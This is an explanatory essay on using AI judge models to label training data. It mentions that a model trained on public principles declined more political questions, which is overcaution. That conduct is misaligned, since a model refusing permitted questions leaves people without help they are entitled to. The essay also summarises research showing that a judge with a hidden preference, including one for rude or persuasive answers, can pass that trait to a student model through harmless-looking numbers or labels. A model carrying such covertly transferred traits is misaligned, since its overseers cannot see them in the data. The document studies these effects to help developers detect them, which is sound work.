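In Coyne's terms, a judge model extends its designers' judgement to new cases, but it has two sets of designers. If the written criteria decide a case, the model extends the small developer's judgement. Otherwise, it extends the judgement of its original developer.

The original developer's judgement has little influence when the two answers barely differ. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o could pass on a chosen value only when the answers were written to differ in values. The same limit probably applies to a judge's unstated leanings.

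### Judges that favour their own students

An unwanted leaning in the finished model is harder to catch if the judge that labelled the training data, or a related model, also does the testing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much judges favour models trained on the judges' own output.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of two pretrained models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the resulting student models against one another. For each student in a pair, the researchers calculated:

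favouritism = (win rate with its own teacher judging − average win rate) / average win rate

The average covers two judges, the student's own teacher and the other student's teacher. The final score is the mean of the two students' scores. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the final score is 20%.

The score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, which corresponds to a win rate of about 62% with one judge and 38% with the other. It was 16.4% for the students of Llama and Gemini, but almost zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students followed the same pattern. Whether a developer can detect a judge's favouritism therefore depends on which other judge they compare it with.

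Most of these experiments trained students on a teacher's answers, but one directly tested preference labels, the kind of data at issue here. The researchers first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written examples. GPT-4o and Gemini then each chose between two responses to every prompt, and the researchers ran DPO on the choices.

| What the Mistral student learned from | Who judged it | Favouritism score |
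|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same two models | 23.6% |
| Answers by a model trained on those answers | The same two models | 19.3–22.3% |
| Answers by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash | Close relatives (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| Answers by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older relatives (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |
| Preference labels by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same two models | 5.2% |

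Preference labels passed on much less of the teacher's taste than whole answers did. A score of 5.2% means winning about 53% of the time with one judge and 47% with the other. The researchers tested labels on only one student model and one pair of judges, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. But it makes sense that labels would pass on less, because a written answer gives the student hundreds of words to imitate, while a label only marks which of two answers to move towards.

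Style accounted for much of the favouritism. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style while keeping their meaning, the score for one GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges could barely recognise their own students' answers when asked, but 82.4% of the time a small text classifier correctly identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from.

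*Preference Leakage* measures a judge's bias in grading, not whether a student model took on its teacher's views about abortion or free speech. Its findings give a small developer a good reason to use different model families for labelling and grading. In a related test, changing the grader's instructions didn't reduce the bias, but correcting its scores against a separate set of examples cut the researchers' measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

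### Can a trait pass through unrelated data?

A judge may also pass on a trait that nobody could find by reading the data. The idea comes from *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat".

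The effect generally requires the teacher and student to share a base model, or at least to have very similar internals. A developer that trains a Llama model on GPT-4o's output doesn't normally meet this condition. The original experiments also used text written by the teacher, so they didn't test preference labels.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile even between copies of the same model. They found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small add-on, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended heavily on the add-on's size, or rank. A Qwen model that normally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers did so in 50.4% after training at rank 32, but in only 22.0% at rank 256. The effect mostly disappeared when the opening instruction in the test differed from the one in training. With the instruction left blank,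 the rank-32 model named wolves in 12.9% of its answers.

This is less reassuring for a small developer than the title suggests, since a team short of hardware is likely to use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues tested whether labels alone can pass on a judge's preferences in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026). A neutral model wrote number sequences, a judge model with a hidden preference for one animal chose between them, and the neutral model was then trained on those choices. Both models were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. After training, the neutral model's preference shifted clearly towards the judge's animal for two of the three animals and weakly for the third.

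In that version, the researchers worked out the judge's choices from its internal probabilities. When they instead asked for a written verdict, as developers normally do, the effect was weaker and sometimes reversed. This is evidence that preference labels can carry a hidden trait under favourable conditions, but only weak evidence that they do so in ordinary use.

Reinforcement learning from a judge's scores gave similar results. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had two small models (one to two billion parameters) write nonsense words or numbers in groups of eight attempts. A judge that preferred one animal scored each attempt by the probability it assigned to the text. To isolate the trait, the researchers compared each run with one in which the judge preferred a different animal. They planned 48 combinations of model, judge, text and animals, and dropped two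 before training. In 17 of the remaining 46, the model's preference shifted toward the judge's at the study's stricter statistical threshold.

Most of the shifts were tiny. According to Kim and Choi, a shift of 0.035, near the middle of the range, changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. Only two combinations produced a detectable change in which animal the model chose when it answered a question.

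Two of their other results matter more for preference labels. In two combinations, they replaced the judge's scores with ranks and found no detectable drop in transfer. Preference labels also record only an order, so they could in principle carry the same signal. The researchers also tested judges built on a different model from the student. None of the 46 combinations with a judge from another model family met their threshold, and neither did any of 16 tests with larger judges, even when the larger judge came from the student's own family.

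They also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. In four of 12 combinations, the judge's preference carried over to the student's answers, even though the student wrote only nonsense words or numbers during training. These traits are closer to what a safety team would worry about than a love of elephants, but the students were again very small models that shared a base model with their judges.

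On this evidence, a developer is most at risk of picking up a hidden trait when it uses its own model, or another copy of the same base, as the judge. Developers may be tempted to do this to save money or avoid another company's terms. Labels from an unrelated model look much safer in this respect, although transfer may still be possible even if small experiments didn't detect it.

### Do shared judges make models alike?

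If many developers use the same judge, their models could end up with the same tastes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found similarities between models that would fit this explanation. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per prompt from each, and used embeddings to compare the answers' meanings. For the 25 models in the main comparison, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71 to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

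The researchers say the cause is unclear. They suggest it may be shared data sources or training on other models' output, and they didn't test whether preference labels contribute.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. Jiang and colleagues gave a sense of scale using answers to unrelated prompts, which are naturally very different. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison, pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.70, so an average similarity of 71% between two models isn't remarkable by itself. Between 20 and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, which the critics treat as the original paper's threshold for convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so the stricter comparison doesn't explain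 all of the similarity they found.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the paper's best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time seemed to produce only two ideas, a river and a weaver. In their sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers used a river and 13.6% a weaver, and there were many rarer images. The models still relied heavily on one idea, but the rarer images appeared without any special instruction, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. A developer may therefore be able to get more variety without retraining.

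In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each example, and compared them with the scores of reward models and judge models. The models matched people less well when the answers were of similar quality and people disagreed about which they preferred. Judge models are therefore a less reliable guide to people's preferences on the questions where the choice of labeller matters most.

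### What the judge's owner allows

A developer that pays for a commercial judge model has to accept the seller's terms of service, which commonly restrict using outputs to train competing models. A preference label is an output, even if it is a single letter. Terms differ between companies and change over time, so a developer needs to check the version it accepts and whether "competing" covers a free research model.

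A developer using an open-weight judge runs the model on its own computers, under the licence published with the weights. Slides from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, CSCS (2026), class the licences of Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models as open and that of Meta's Llama as only partly open. An open licence usually makes using such a judge easier, but the developer still has to check for conditions on outputs, because permission to run or modify a model doesn't always include permission to train another model on its outputs.

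The most prominent dispute over these limits began on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's output. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method in general, but says the three developers broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

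Anthropic attributes over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. It says some were rubric-based grading tasks "that made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". If this is accurate, DeepSeek was getting synthetic scores from a competitor. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the exchanges involved grading. Even if all of them did and each produced one score, 150,000 scores would cover only about 19,000 prompts with eight answers each.

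Anthropic also says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek chose the task and the criteria, and used Claude's ability to serve DeepSeek's own policy. This suggests that a model trained by a judge may not simply inherit the judge's values.

All of these claims come from Anthropic. It says it used technical records to trace the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, but its post contains no logs or rubrics that outsiders could check. Anthropic competes with the three companies and uses the allegations to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

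*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes no response from the accused companies but describes sceptical reactions online. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had trained its models on pirated books. The criticism of Anthropic's consistency is fair, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model.

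The Chinese government has rejected the American accusations more broadly. In July 2026, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's newest model, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The ministry also argued that the United States had offered no factual or legal grounds for punishment (The Next Web's *China accuses the US of 'AI hegemonism' and threatens countermeasures*). In September, the foreign ministry dismissed a joint advisory by US intelligence agencies as smears and credited China's progress to self-reliance (The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Neither ministry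 addressed the claim about rubric grading in these statements.

### Criteria that a developer can rerun

Synthetic labels also give a small developer control over the labeling criteria that bought labels don't. The developer writes the criteria, can publish them, and can be sure that the judge model received exactly that text, without a supplier's additions.

The developer can also measure how each rule affects the labels. Suppose it removes a sentence about political neutrality from the criteria and has the judge label the same 40,000 pairs again, for about $240 at the lower price used earlier. Some labels will change by chance, so it should also rerun the original criteria. If 200 labels change in that rerun and 800 change without the sentence, removing the sentence accounts for roughly 600 of the changes. At $10 per pair, people could review all 800 changed pairs for $8,000, while having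 them label all 40,000 pairs twice would cost $800,000.

A similar test can expose the judge's own leanings. The developer gives the same pairs and criteria to judges from two unrelated model families and reads the pairs on which they disagree. The written criteria didn't settle the choice in those cases, so the developer can add a rule or ask people to decide. The test won't find leanings that both judges share, and there may be many of those, given how similar models' answers can be.

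This kind of control depends on keeping access to the judge. Li and colleagues had to use Gemini 2.0 for their last experiment because Gemini 1.5 had been withdrawn. A developer that keeps a copy of an open-weight judge can repeat its labelling years later and let others do the same.

Written criteria leave some discretion to a model judge, as they do to a human labeller. But a developer with $500,000 can inspect or repeat little of how human labellers used theirs. If it mainly wants to know which values it trained on, published criteria and an open-weight judge are probably better than a single contract for human labels. People still need to check the disputed cases.

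### Apertus and the Swiss AI Charter

Apertus, a family of fully open models, comes close to this approach. According to the technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the models come from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and from CSCS, which also supported the work with a grant. Rietz-Pankoke, Russo and Anchisi have since announced a newer version in *Apertus 1.5*.

CSCS says the project trained Apertus's behaviour "without direct human feedback". Instead, several open-weight models judged its answers against the published Swiss AI Charter. The Decoder's article on the first release, *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*, mentions only one judge. It says the charter draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building, and that the team applied it to sensitive topics.

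For ordinary topics, the first version of Apertus got its scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, so the charter governed only part of the training. The word "direct" in CSCS's description matters because a reward model is itself trained on preference labels made by people or other models. Someone who wants to know why Apertus tends toward a certain tone or length would have to look at Skywork's data as well as the charter.

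The charter's authority is also limited. CSCS describes it as "our current view on how AI models ought to behave", which makes it an extension of the designers' judgement in Coyne's sense. Basing it on the constitution gives the designers a public standard to answer to, but the Swiss public didn't choose these principles for a chatbot or decide what neutrality requires in a particular conversation. Judge models trained by other developers determine that. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the public's principles about impartiality seem to have made a model decline more political questions, and a principle of neutrality could easily do the same.

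The judges' approval during training can't show that Apertus follows its charter, because Apertus learned to satisfy those judges. A better test would start from the model as it was before this training, train one copy with the charter and another without it, and have people or unrelated judges compare their answers on sensitive topics. CSCS lists the weights, training code and training data as open, so an outside group could run this test, or replace the charter with its own and see what changes.
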